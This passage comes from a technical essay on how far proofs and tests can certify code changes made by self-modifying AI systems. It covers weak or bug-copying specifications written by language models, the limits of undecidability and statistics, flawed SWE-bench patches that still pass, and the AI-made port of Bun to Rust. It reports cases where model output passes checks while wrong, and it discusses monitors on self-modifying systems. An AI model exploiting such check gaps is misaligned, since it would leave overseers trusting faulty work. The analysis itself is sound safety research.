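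Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, is stricter because every verified component must have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. On one set of problems in the Rust language, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. These are the error rates that remained with proof as the main part of the checker. Some of the failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves, and they could not separate these from specification errors, but the hidden tests may also have missed some faults.

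On the second set, the researchers also checked the specifications of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed these checks, which included whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A weak specification does no harm while the program happens to be correct, but a self-modifying system that kept it for later versions could accept a faulty one.

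Other studies also find that weakness is a common fault in specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) sorted 115 failed Dafny specifications and found 60 too weak, 51 that the verifier could not prove and only 4 trivial. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) reports on models that added assertions to correct programs. Assertions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model, scored 0.63 for holding when the correct program ran, but only 0.26 for rejecting versions with deliberate bugs.

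*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) is more encouraging. Only a small fraction of the specifications contradicted themselves, which matters because anything can be proved from a contradiction. The models mainly struggled to write specifications that compiled and gave the verifier enough information to complete a proof. The verifier detects these failures, so they waste effort but don't cause false acceptances. However, it can't detect when a specification is weaker than its author intended.

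Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this danger in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* Their benchmark contains 1,403 C programs from programming contests, of which 903 give wrong answers. Models including GPT-5.5 were given the written requirement and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and were asked to write a formal specification. If the program is wrong, verifying it against a faithful specification should fail. Some wrong programs passed anyway, either because the specification was too weak to expose the bug or because the model had copied the program's mistaken behaviour into it. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve the problem. A rival method based on reasoning in ordinary language was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

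Having the same model write both a change and its specification weakens the redundancy that protected the older systems, because one misunderstanding can produce the two matching mistakes that Fonseca and colleagues described.

### A specification for "the same goals"

People can agree on what a correct specification of the `view` function would contain. But there is no agreed formal definition of what it means for a change to preserve a system's goals, and each obvious candidate has a gap.

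One candidate requirement is that the code of the utility function stay the same. But that function scores descriptions of the world produced by another part of the system, so a change to that part can alter what the system pursues. A stricter candidate requires the new version to behave exactly like the old one on every input, which rules out most improvements other than greater speed. The Gödel machine's rule requires a change to increase expected utility according to the present utility function. This rule needs a formal model of the environment, and it preserves any mistake in the original function.

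A system could therefore correctly prove the wrong property. Wang and colleagues could detect misleading specifications because contest problems come with test cases and known answers, but designers have nothing comparable for checking goals.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, sets this difficulty aside by assuming a fixed, formally stated safety property. He argues that even then, nobody could certify a self-modifying general AI. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

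His main result applies this to self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into a modified one, in a way that depends only on what the original computes. Suppose that Φ makes at least one safe program, q, unsafe. Suppose also that a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and that Φ leaves it unsafe. The proof can then go as follows:

1. Take any program x and build a program h that first runs x. If x stops, h goes on to behave exactly like q.
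2. If x stops, h is safe, and Φ makes it unsafe.
3. If x never stops, h never produces any output, so it is unsafe both before and after the modification.
4. An algorithm that could always tell whether Φ preserves a program's status, safe or unsafe, could therefore tell whether x stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

This result about arbitrary programs is sound. Gumbau Mezquita draws from it the stronger conclusion that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next modification will be safe too. He infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

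The stronger conclusion does not follow. Suppose that Φ replaces every program with one that never produces any output. This rule meets all his assumptions, but it makes every safe program unsafe, so the only undecidable part is whether the original program was safe. Under some other rules, whether the modification makes a program unsafe is undecidable even for programs known to be safe, but that means only that no single algorithm can decide it for all of them. A system may still be able to prove whether the particular change it wants to make is safe.

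Another of his theorems concerns checkers that observe a program on a finite set of inputs. Such a checker will accept a program that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Testing does have this limit, and he extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time. But a proof can avoid it by working from the code, as the proof for the `view` function did.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his main result no longer applies if the system may use only "a small, fixed set of permitted transformations", though he says this would sacrifice some of its ability to improve. Steinhardt made the same point more hopefully in his reply to MIRI, arguing that an AI can choose changes that are easy to verify. He did not think it very restrictive to reject safe changes that lack a proof. Fallenstein agreed that undecidability was not the problem, since MIRI's concern was the Löbian obstacle.

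Undecidability does not raise the residual error rate of a checker that accepts a change only when it has a proof. If the search for a proof runs out of time, the checker rejects the change. The system therefore loses some sound improvements, but undecidability causes no false acceptances. We cannot tell from Rice's theorem how many useful improvements the system would lose.

### Shared errors and fresh ones

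The errors that a proof does leave can accumulate in different ways. Let s be the probability that something every proof relies on is wrong, such as an axiom or the model of the processor. Let q be the probability that a change has a fault of its own despite a valid proof, for example because its new specification is too weak. If these risks are independent, then after n changes

total error ≤ 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)ⁿ

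Yudkowsky's case for proof corresponds to q = 0, so the limit stays at s. If s is 1% and q is 0.1%, the limit rises to 2.0% after 10 changes and about 64% after 1,000. The VCG results suggest that q could be much larger than 0.1% when a model writes a new specification for each change, but they come from short programming problems and one model.

A system can reduce q by using the same specification for many changes. For instance, if every new version must give the same outputs as the old one, a mistake in that requirement is a shared error. But such a requirement cannot cover a change meant to give the system a new ability.

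The formula's limit is also useless for a complex proof checker that almost certainly contains some bug, because s is then close to 1. The remaining error depends on how often a change triggers the bug. The faulty IronFleet tool passed wrong programs only when the prover crashed, which could happen whenever a machine ran short of memory, so the risk recurred with each verification run. Fonseca and colleagues recommended testing that the verifier rejects programs that should fail. Their testing toolkit, which includes such checks, can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found, including this IronFleet bug.

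## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

When a change has no proof, the usual evidence for it is a run of tests. Code that passes them all may still contain faults, but engineers can calculate a statistical upper limit on its failure rate from the number of tests it passed without a failure. A few thousand tests support a limit of one in a thousand. A limit of one in a billion takes billions of tests, so engineers have looked for other evidence to combine with testing.

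### The 3/n limit

Suppose that a program has a failure rate p and undergoes n independent tests. It passes each one with probability 1 − p, so it passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is about −3. A program with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. A thousand clean tests therefore support a failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For small n, the exact limit is a little lower than 3/n. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tries each new agent on ten tasks, and by the exact formula, an agent that solved all ten might still fail on up to 26% of similar tasks.

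After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.6/n at 99% confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that meets 4,602 demands without failing. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an emergency in which it should shut down a reactor. This record supports 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. (The figure comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Without that assumption, it would be 4,603.) Supporting a failure rate below one in a billion at the same confidence would take about 4.6 billion tests without a failure, or about 146 years at one test per second.

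A record of one failure in n tests still puts a 95% upper limit of about 4.7/n on the failure rate, as long as nobody changes the code. But developers normally repair the fault, and the repaired program is a different one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no bound on how much worse it could make the program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was a long run without failure. A self-modifying system has this problem after every change.

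### Averages and rare failures

In the dispute over 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Steinhardt was right that enormous confidence about an average is cheap. By Hoeffding's inequality, the following number of tests is enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If ε is 0.01, reducing the probability of error to 5% takes about 18,400 tests. Reducing it to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes 1.2 million, only 63 times as many, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

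For a clean record, the corresponding formula is:

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

Here too, raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of tests by only 4.6. Lowering p, the limit on the failure rate, has a much larger effect because the number of tests is proportional to 1/p. Going from one in a thousand to one in a billion takes a million times as many tests. Every score helps to estimate an average, but a single test provides almost no information about a rare failure unless the failure happens.

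The line 0 fault in `view` causes a failure once in 2,000 calls, so an estimate of the success rate accurate to one percentage point would not reveal it. A thousand tests drawn at random from the agent's real calls would have a 61% chance of missing the fault. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 6,000 tests.

### What one in a billion would take

A US civil aviation guideline called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The guideline's limit formally excluded software faults, but they considered it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantified every other risk.

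*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testing would take for a similar target at NASA, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A precise estimate requires more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

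Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running as long again without failure. For an even chance of a billion more hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with strong confidence in the program. In one example, an observer who can test for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe, before testing begins, that the program can run that long.

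Both papers considered whether repairing faults as they appear could shorten the process. Statistical models can use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the repaired program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times the estimate after 130. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find.

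Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems, published by E. N. Adams in 1984, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand hours of testing has roughly a 1 in 44,000 chance of triggering such a fault. But if 10,000 copies of the program run continuously, the fault will cause about two errors a year.

Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after testers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, it would meet the aviation target once testers had removed 23 bugs. The last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

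Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions produce. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

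Testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently to the degree required. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still show no shared failure. An AI could easily write many versions of a change, but versions from the same model may share more misunderstandings than versions from separate teams.

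### Faster tests

These figures depend heavily on how long a test takes. Most of Butler and Finelli's figures assume that testing runs no faster than real use. They calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They thought this offered little help with flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second.

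Some parts of an AI's scaffolding are much easier to test. If a call to a small function takes a microsecond, a computer can make three billion calls in 50 minutes. But if a programming task takes an agent ten minutes, three billion such tasks would keep 10,000 agents busy for almost six years. A self-modifying system could therefore run enough tests to support a failure rate limit of one in a billion for a simple tool, but not for its own performance on long tasks.

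In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their work after 20 years and thought its basic message still held. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier one. They argued that the lowest failure rate anyone can establish depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget, and is not fixed at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, as readers of their work often assumed. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the testing software checks the outputs correctly.

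### The conditions behind the limit

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are independent, come from the operational profile and are judged reliably. A thousand slight variations on one request are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than a single request. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) notes that software failures often depend on one another over short periods. It suggests counting a whole mission, such as one flight, as a single use, because separate missions are closer to independent.

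The operational profile matters because a program's failure rate depends on the setting in which it runs. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that no one knew how to convert a failure rate for one setting into a rate for another. A self-modifying agent can change the setting, since a new version may use its tools differently, for example by requesting line 0 more often. Tests drawn from the old version's calls then no longer match real use, which was Yudkowsky's objection in his barrel example.

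Engineers call whatever judges a test's outputs an oracle. If an oracle recognises a random half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always overlooks a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can establish a limit on how often that kind occurs. When a change is supposed to leave every output the same, the old version can serve as the oracle. A change that adds a new ability needs another judge. If that judge is a language model, its mistakes affect the limit too.

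### The probability of perfection

A low failure rate can still mean frequent failures over a long period of use. Bertolino and Strigini compare three safety-critical systems. A nuclear plant's protection system might face only 60 demands in 30 years, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands gives it a 94% chance of never failing. An airliner type might make 3.6 million flights, and even a failure rate of one in ten million flights gives it only a 70% chance of never failing. A critical part in a popular car might be used on three billion trips. With a failure rate of one in a billion trips, it has a 5% chance of never failing.

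For systems with such heavy use, they propose estimating the probability of perfection, P, instead of a failure rate. The probability of surviving T uses is then:

P(no failure in T uses) = P + (1 − P) × P(no failure in T uses, if faulty)

The probability that a system never fails, however long people use it, is at least P. If P is 90%, each of the three systems has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

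Perfection also depends less on the operational profile. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) explain in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a claim of perfection still applies in a new setting if the possible demands and the correct responses are the same, even if some demands become more frequent. That would be useful for an agent whose habits change from one version to the next.

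Bertolino and Strigini thought a probability of perfection above 90% was plausible in only a few cases. One was an extremely simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. Another was a claim about one specific kind of failure that a formal proof rules out. They gave popular word processors a negligible chance of perfection. By this standard, a change of a few lines might qualify, but a whole coding agent would not. The probability must also be based on evidence other than the tests, such as the record of similar changes or an argument about the code.

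A program that is very likely to be free of faults still needs testing, because it may be extremely unreliable if it does have one. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

### Combining perfection with clean tests

Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, a probability assigned before testing. Usually an assessor must say how probable every possible failure rate is, which few people can do. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few of these beliefs, and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest.

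If the assessor states only the probability of perfection, Strigini and Povyakalo show that in the worst case all the remaining probability falls on a single failure rate, q. After n clean tests, the probability that the program is faulty is:

(1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Multiplying this by q gives the chance of failure on the next use. The worst value of q is intermediate, because a program with a high failure rate would probably have failed a test, and one with a very low rate is unlikely to fail on the next use.

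For example, a change might have a prior probability of perfection of 0.9 and pass 4,602 tests without a failure. The figures below are a new calculation with this formula, not published results. The value of q that makes failure on the next use most likely is about one in 4,430. A program with that failure rate has a 35% chance of passing every test, so the clean record lowers the probability that the change is faulty from 10% to 3.8%. The chance of failure on the next use is then 3.8% of one in 4,430, or about 9 in a million. An assessor who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely would put it at 217 in a million.

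The results are less reassuring over a longer period. The table shows the highest possible chance of at least one failure and the value of q that produces it.

| Future uses | Worst failure rate of a faulty program | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4,430 | 0.0009% |
| 4,602 | 1 in 6,390 | 2.6% |
| 46,020 | 1 in 18,600 | 7.3% |
| 460,200 | 1 in 97,600 | 9.5% |
| Unlimited | Close to 0 | Close to 10% |

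The worst-case failure rate falls as the period grows, because a fault that causes failures less often is more likely to escape the tests, and a longer period gives it time to cause one. A fault that causes a failure once in ten million uses has a 99.95% chance of escaping all 4,602 tests. If that is the only kind of fault the change could have, passing every test leaves its probability at almost exactly 10%, and enough use will trigger the fault if it is present. Each row needs its own worst case, since Strigini and Povyakalo warn that the most pessimistic prior for one question may be optimistic for another.

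Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure for whole collections of priors. They model failures as a Bernoulli process, in which each use has the same, independent chance of failing, so the results don't cover an agent that starts using the code differently.

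### Can clean tests show that a program is perfect?

*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) examines how much failure-free tests should raise the probability that a program is perfect, meaning it has no faults. In one example, the assessor starts with a 90% probability of perfection and 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. That leaves a 9% probability that the program has a fault but fails less than once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, any such fault is too rare for feasible testing to find, so the tests can eliminate only the 1% probability of a higher failure rate. Ten thousand failure-free tests raise the probability of perfection to 90.9%, and more tests cannot raise it further, because eliminating that 1% leaves 0.9/0.99, or 90.9%.

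Zhao and colleagues found this too pessimistic, since few assessors would put so much probability on failure rates just above zero. They repeated the calculation with smoother priors that met the same two conditions. The probability of perfection then rose to 92.8% after 1,000 clean tests, 98.0% after 10,000 and 99.75% after 100,000. They did not claim these numbers were realistic for any actual system.

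The difference between 90.9% and 99.75% comes entirely from how likely the assessor thought very rare faults were before testing. Tests cannot settle this, because a perfect program and one with an extremely rare fault can both pass every test. Adams's data support the more pessimistic view, since very rare faults made up a large share of the total. But his data came from large systems, and a change of a few lines has fewer places where such a fault could occur. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed an experiment to check whether confidence that software has no faults leads to sound predictions of how long it will run without failing.

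### Relying less on one program

Engineers can also design a system so that no single program needs an extremely low failure rate. Bishop and colleagues report, for example, that the software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second layer of protection. Later tests under realistic conditions supported the revised figure with high confidence.

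Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed a calculation for a related design, which Zhao and colleagues describe. A complex program, A, works alongside a program B that is simple enough to be perfect, and the whole system fails only if both do. If A has a failure rate a, and B has a probability b of being imperfect, then:

P(system fails on one demand) ≤ a × b

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This calculation assumes that whether B is imperfect is independent of whether A fails on that demand. The failures of A and B need not be independent, because the calculation treats an imperfect B as failing whenever A does.

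A self-modifying system could use this design, with a small, unchanging monitor that blocks certain dangerous actions by the part that changes. But the one-in-a-million figure is an average over a 99% chance that the monitor always works and a 1% chance that it may miss every failure of A. That 1% risk does not average out over many demands, because the same monitor handles all of them.

### When the argument itself is wrong

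All these calculations assume that the argument for a low failure rate is sound. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly a safety assessment can be wrong. They include this possibility directly. Suppose that an assessor has confidence c in an argument that the failure rate is at most L, and is sure that the rate is at most H even if the argument is wrong. Then:

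P(failure on next use) ≤ c × L + (1 − c) × H

If an argument gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is one in a billion, and the rate is at most one in 1,000 if the argument is wrong, the expected failure rate is at most about one in 100,000. Almost all of that comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Replacing one in a billion with zero would make no noticeable difference, so a stronger claim helps only if it also reduces the doubt.

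If the assessor cannot set any limit on how bad the program might be, H is 1. Bishop and colleagues calculated that an assessor in this position would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 to claim a rate of one in 1,000. Before testing, an assessor with 99% confidence in a rate below one in 2,000 can claim only about one in 95. After 50 realistic tests without a failure, the worst-case estimate falls to about one in 1,750.

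Further progress is slower. In an example from Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, an assessor has 80% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions. The worst-case estimate falls to one in 10,000 only after about 1,000 missions without an accident. They recommend deploying new systems in small numbers at first and monitoring them closely. A self-modifying system could similarly give each new version limited work before relying on it to make further changes.

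## How often are changes that pass their tests wrong?

The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Developers usually write tests by hand, one for each case they think of, and no formula converts a pass on such tests into a failure rate, so researchers have to measure how many faulty changes get through. Their results range from about 1% to well over half, largely because they define "wrong" differently. Depending on the study, a change is wrong if it fails stronger tests, behaves differently from a known good fix, would not satisfy the project's maintainers, or causes trouble later.

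### Automatic program repair

Littlewood and Strigini warned that human programmers can introduce a new fault when they repair an old one. Some of the first figures for machines came from automatic program repair, in which a tool typically tries many small edits to a faulty program and keeps any that pass all the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites two studies from 2015. Zichao Qi and colleagues found that most of the patches (proposed edits) that passed the tests amounted to deleting the functionality in question. Matias Martinez and colleagues read 84 patches that had passed and found only 11 correct.

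An edit that deletes a feature can pass because tests often check that a crash is gone but not that the feature still works. The number of candidates also affects how many accepted edits are wrong. Suppose that one edit in 10,000 is correct, and that one wrong edit in 1,000 passes the tests. Out of 10,000 edits, about ten wrong ones will pass along with the correct one, so about 91% of the accepted edits are wrong even though the tests rejected 99.9% of the wrong ones.

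Language models propose far fewer hopeless edits. Wang and colleagues also point out that repair tools had access to the tests, so their patches could pass the tests without fixing the bug, a problem called overfitting. Coding agents on SWE-bench work from a written description of the problem and never see the tests used to evaluate their patches.

### Running stronger tests

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that a project's developers fixed, and their patch serves as the reference fix. An agent's patch must pass tests that failed before the reference fix, without breaking tests that already passed. Most of the studies below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to select them and remove tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

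SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they made the reference fix. Wang and colleagues ran each project's other tests on 877 passing patches from three leading agents, excluding tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed. A self-modifying system could avoid this kind of false acceptance by running every test it already has.

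In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new tests and looked for cases where the agent's patch and the reference fix gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each case. One task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only data missing from both. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately and raised an error if the remaining lists had different lengths, so it passed the test but failed whenever only x had a gap.

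The new tests showed that the original tests were weak in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier-to-run set of 300 tasks, 23 tasks had weak tests, and 170 of their 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. These rates apply only to the tasks with weak tests. Over all 500 tasks, the new tests rejected 7 of the top agent's 275 accepted patches (2.5%) and 3 of the runner-up's 271 (1.1%). The new tests came from a 2024 model and could miss faults too, so the true shares are probably higher.

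Some of those losses came from a bug in the program SWE-bench uses to read test logs, not from weak tests. The program could not handle a test name that ran over two lines. In one project it mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for the name of a test. Fixing the program exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did. The IronFleet tool that missed an error message was also a faulty checker.

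### Comparing a patch with the reference fix

Wang and colleagues checked whether patches behave exactly like the reference fix by having a language model write tests that would pass on one and fail on the other. They found such tests for 29.6% of the 877 patches.

*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure from a different method. The researchers collected 331 patches that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified, all from one agent running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. For each patch, a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed inputs likely to reveal a difference from the reference fix. Separate copies of that model then predicted what each version would do, without seeing the other version. This flagged 109 patches. The researchers ran both versions on suitable inputs and confirmed a difference in 94 of them, or 28.4% of all 331 patches.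 Another 14 differences did not reproduce, and one result was inconclusive. The researchers did not check the unflagged patches this way, so they may have missed some differences.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix is not always wrong. In one confirmed case, the reference fix clears a stored cache for every database, while the agent's patch clears it only for the default one. How much this matters, if at all, depends on how people use the program. A patch may also handle an extra case that the reference fix ignores. Kachroo and colleagues note that comparing the two patches alone cannot show whether such an addition is an improvement, because that depends on what the task was meant to achieve.

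Wang and colleagues tried to determine whether a sample of 77 patches that differed from the reference fix were correct. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51 because the task description did not specify the behaviour in question. For example, one task asked for a fix to an error when saving a figure to a file. The description does not mention the figure's link to its display window, which the agent's patch discards and the reference fix keeps available after reloading.

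Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the stated problem but broke something else. One of these was supposed to stop a geometry program from wrongly reporting an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch turned off the error in a certain mode, so in that mode the program also accepted imaginary coordinates. Six other patches fixed only part of the problem, three contained harmful unrelated changes, and two had plain coding errors in lines that no test ran. Running all of the project's tests would have caught only 11 of the 22.

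Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample, and from the patches that had failed the project's other tests, that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a range of about 8% to 14%. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

The 94 differences that Kachroo and colleagues confirmed probably include a similar mixture. If the proportions match Wang's, about 27 would be definite errors (8% of the 331 patches), about 62 would be undecidable and 5 would be harmless. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different agents and looked for differences in different ways, but it shows why 28.4% should not be read as an error rate.

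*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that did not use automated comparison, examined patches by an agent based on GPT-4, a much weaker model. Of the patches that passed on SWE-bench Verified, 12.5% were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. The total, 22.3%, is within the range of 11% to 31%.

### Asking the maintainers

The maintainers who decide which changes a project adopts can reject a patch for reasons that no test covers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had adopted.

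The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection partly reflects the reviewer's taste. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, the maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

This half includes patches with poor style or needlessly long code. Only two of METR's categories count as residual error: patches that fail to solve the problem or contain bugs, and patches that break other code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors. Untidy code doesn't make the present version wrong, though it does make the code harder for a system to modify later.

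METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, but METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore a patch's lack of new tests, which favoured the AI.

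### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified largely concerns the opposite error, in which tests reject correct solutions. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) dates the audit to February 23, 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because the audit selected tasks that models often failed, it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict but not tests that are too weak. METR had its maintainers review a small number of failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task.

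Rejecting correct changes can raise the residual error rate, even if no more faulty changes get through. In the earlier example, the tests accepted 760 sound changes and 20 faulty ones, an error rate of 2.6%. If stricter tests had rejected half of those sound changes and none of the faulty ones, the rate would have been 20 out of 400, or 5%.

### The port of Bun to Rust

All of these patches were small. In METR's sample, the average reference fix changed about 17 lines. Claude made a far larger change in May 2026, when it translated all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he wanted Rust's protection against memory errors, which had caused many of Bun's crashes.

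Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once for 11 days, and the finished change added about a million lines, too many for a person to review in that time. Sumner read parts of it and had other copies of Claude criticise each change, but his main condition for adopting the new version was that it pass Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they run on either version. On Linux, the suite includes 60,624 tests that make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port on May 14, once every test had passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody had deleted or skipped any tests.

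By July 8, the Bun team knew of 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, Bun used a function called `assert` to check the result of an operation, and the operation ran every time. Claude translated it into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which developers use for checks that should be left out of the released program. The operation was left out along with the check, so a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects. Another regression came from a placeholder that Claude never replaced. It reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

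People had chosen the 1.39 million checks to cover the features and past bugs they knew about, so passing them all did not support a failure rate below about two in a million, as it would have if the checks had been independent samples of real use. Running them again would not have revealed a missing operation that none of them depended on.

The 19 regressions are hard to turn into a rate. Dividing them by the 6,502 edits that Claude saved gives 0.3%, but those edits didn't each have to pass the test suite. The whole port passed as a single change, and it was faulty. The count also covers only what people had noticed in eight weeks, before the first stable release. A faulty change can easily be a large improvement, which the strict measure of total error ignores. Sumner lists 128 bugs from the last Zig version that the new version fixes.

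The port also comes close to self-modification, because Claude rewrote part of the software that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Sumner did the work with Claude Code, which has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17. Willison (2026), a programmer, checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release. Sumner says Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

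### What a revert rate measures

An organisation that adopts thousands of small changes can count how often its developers revert, or undo, one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are changes submitted for review.

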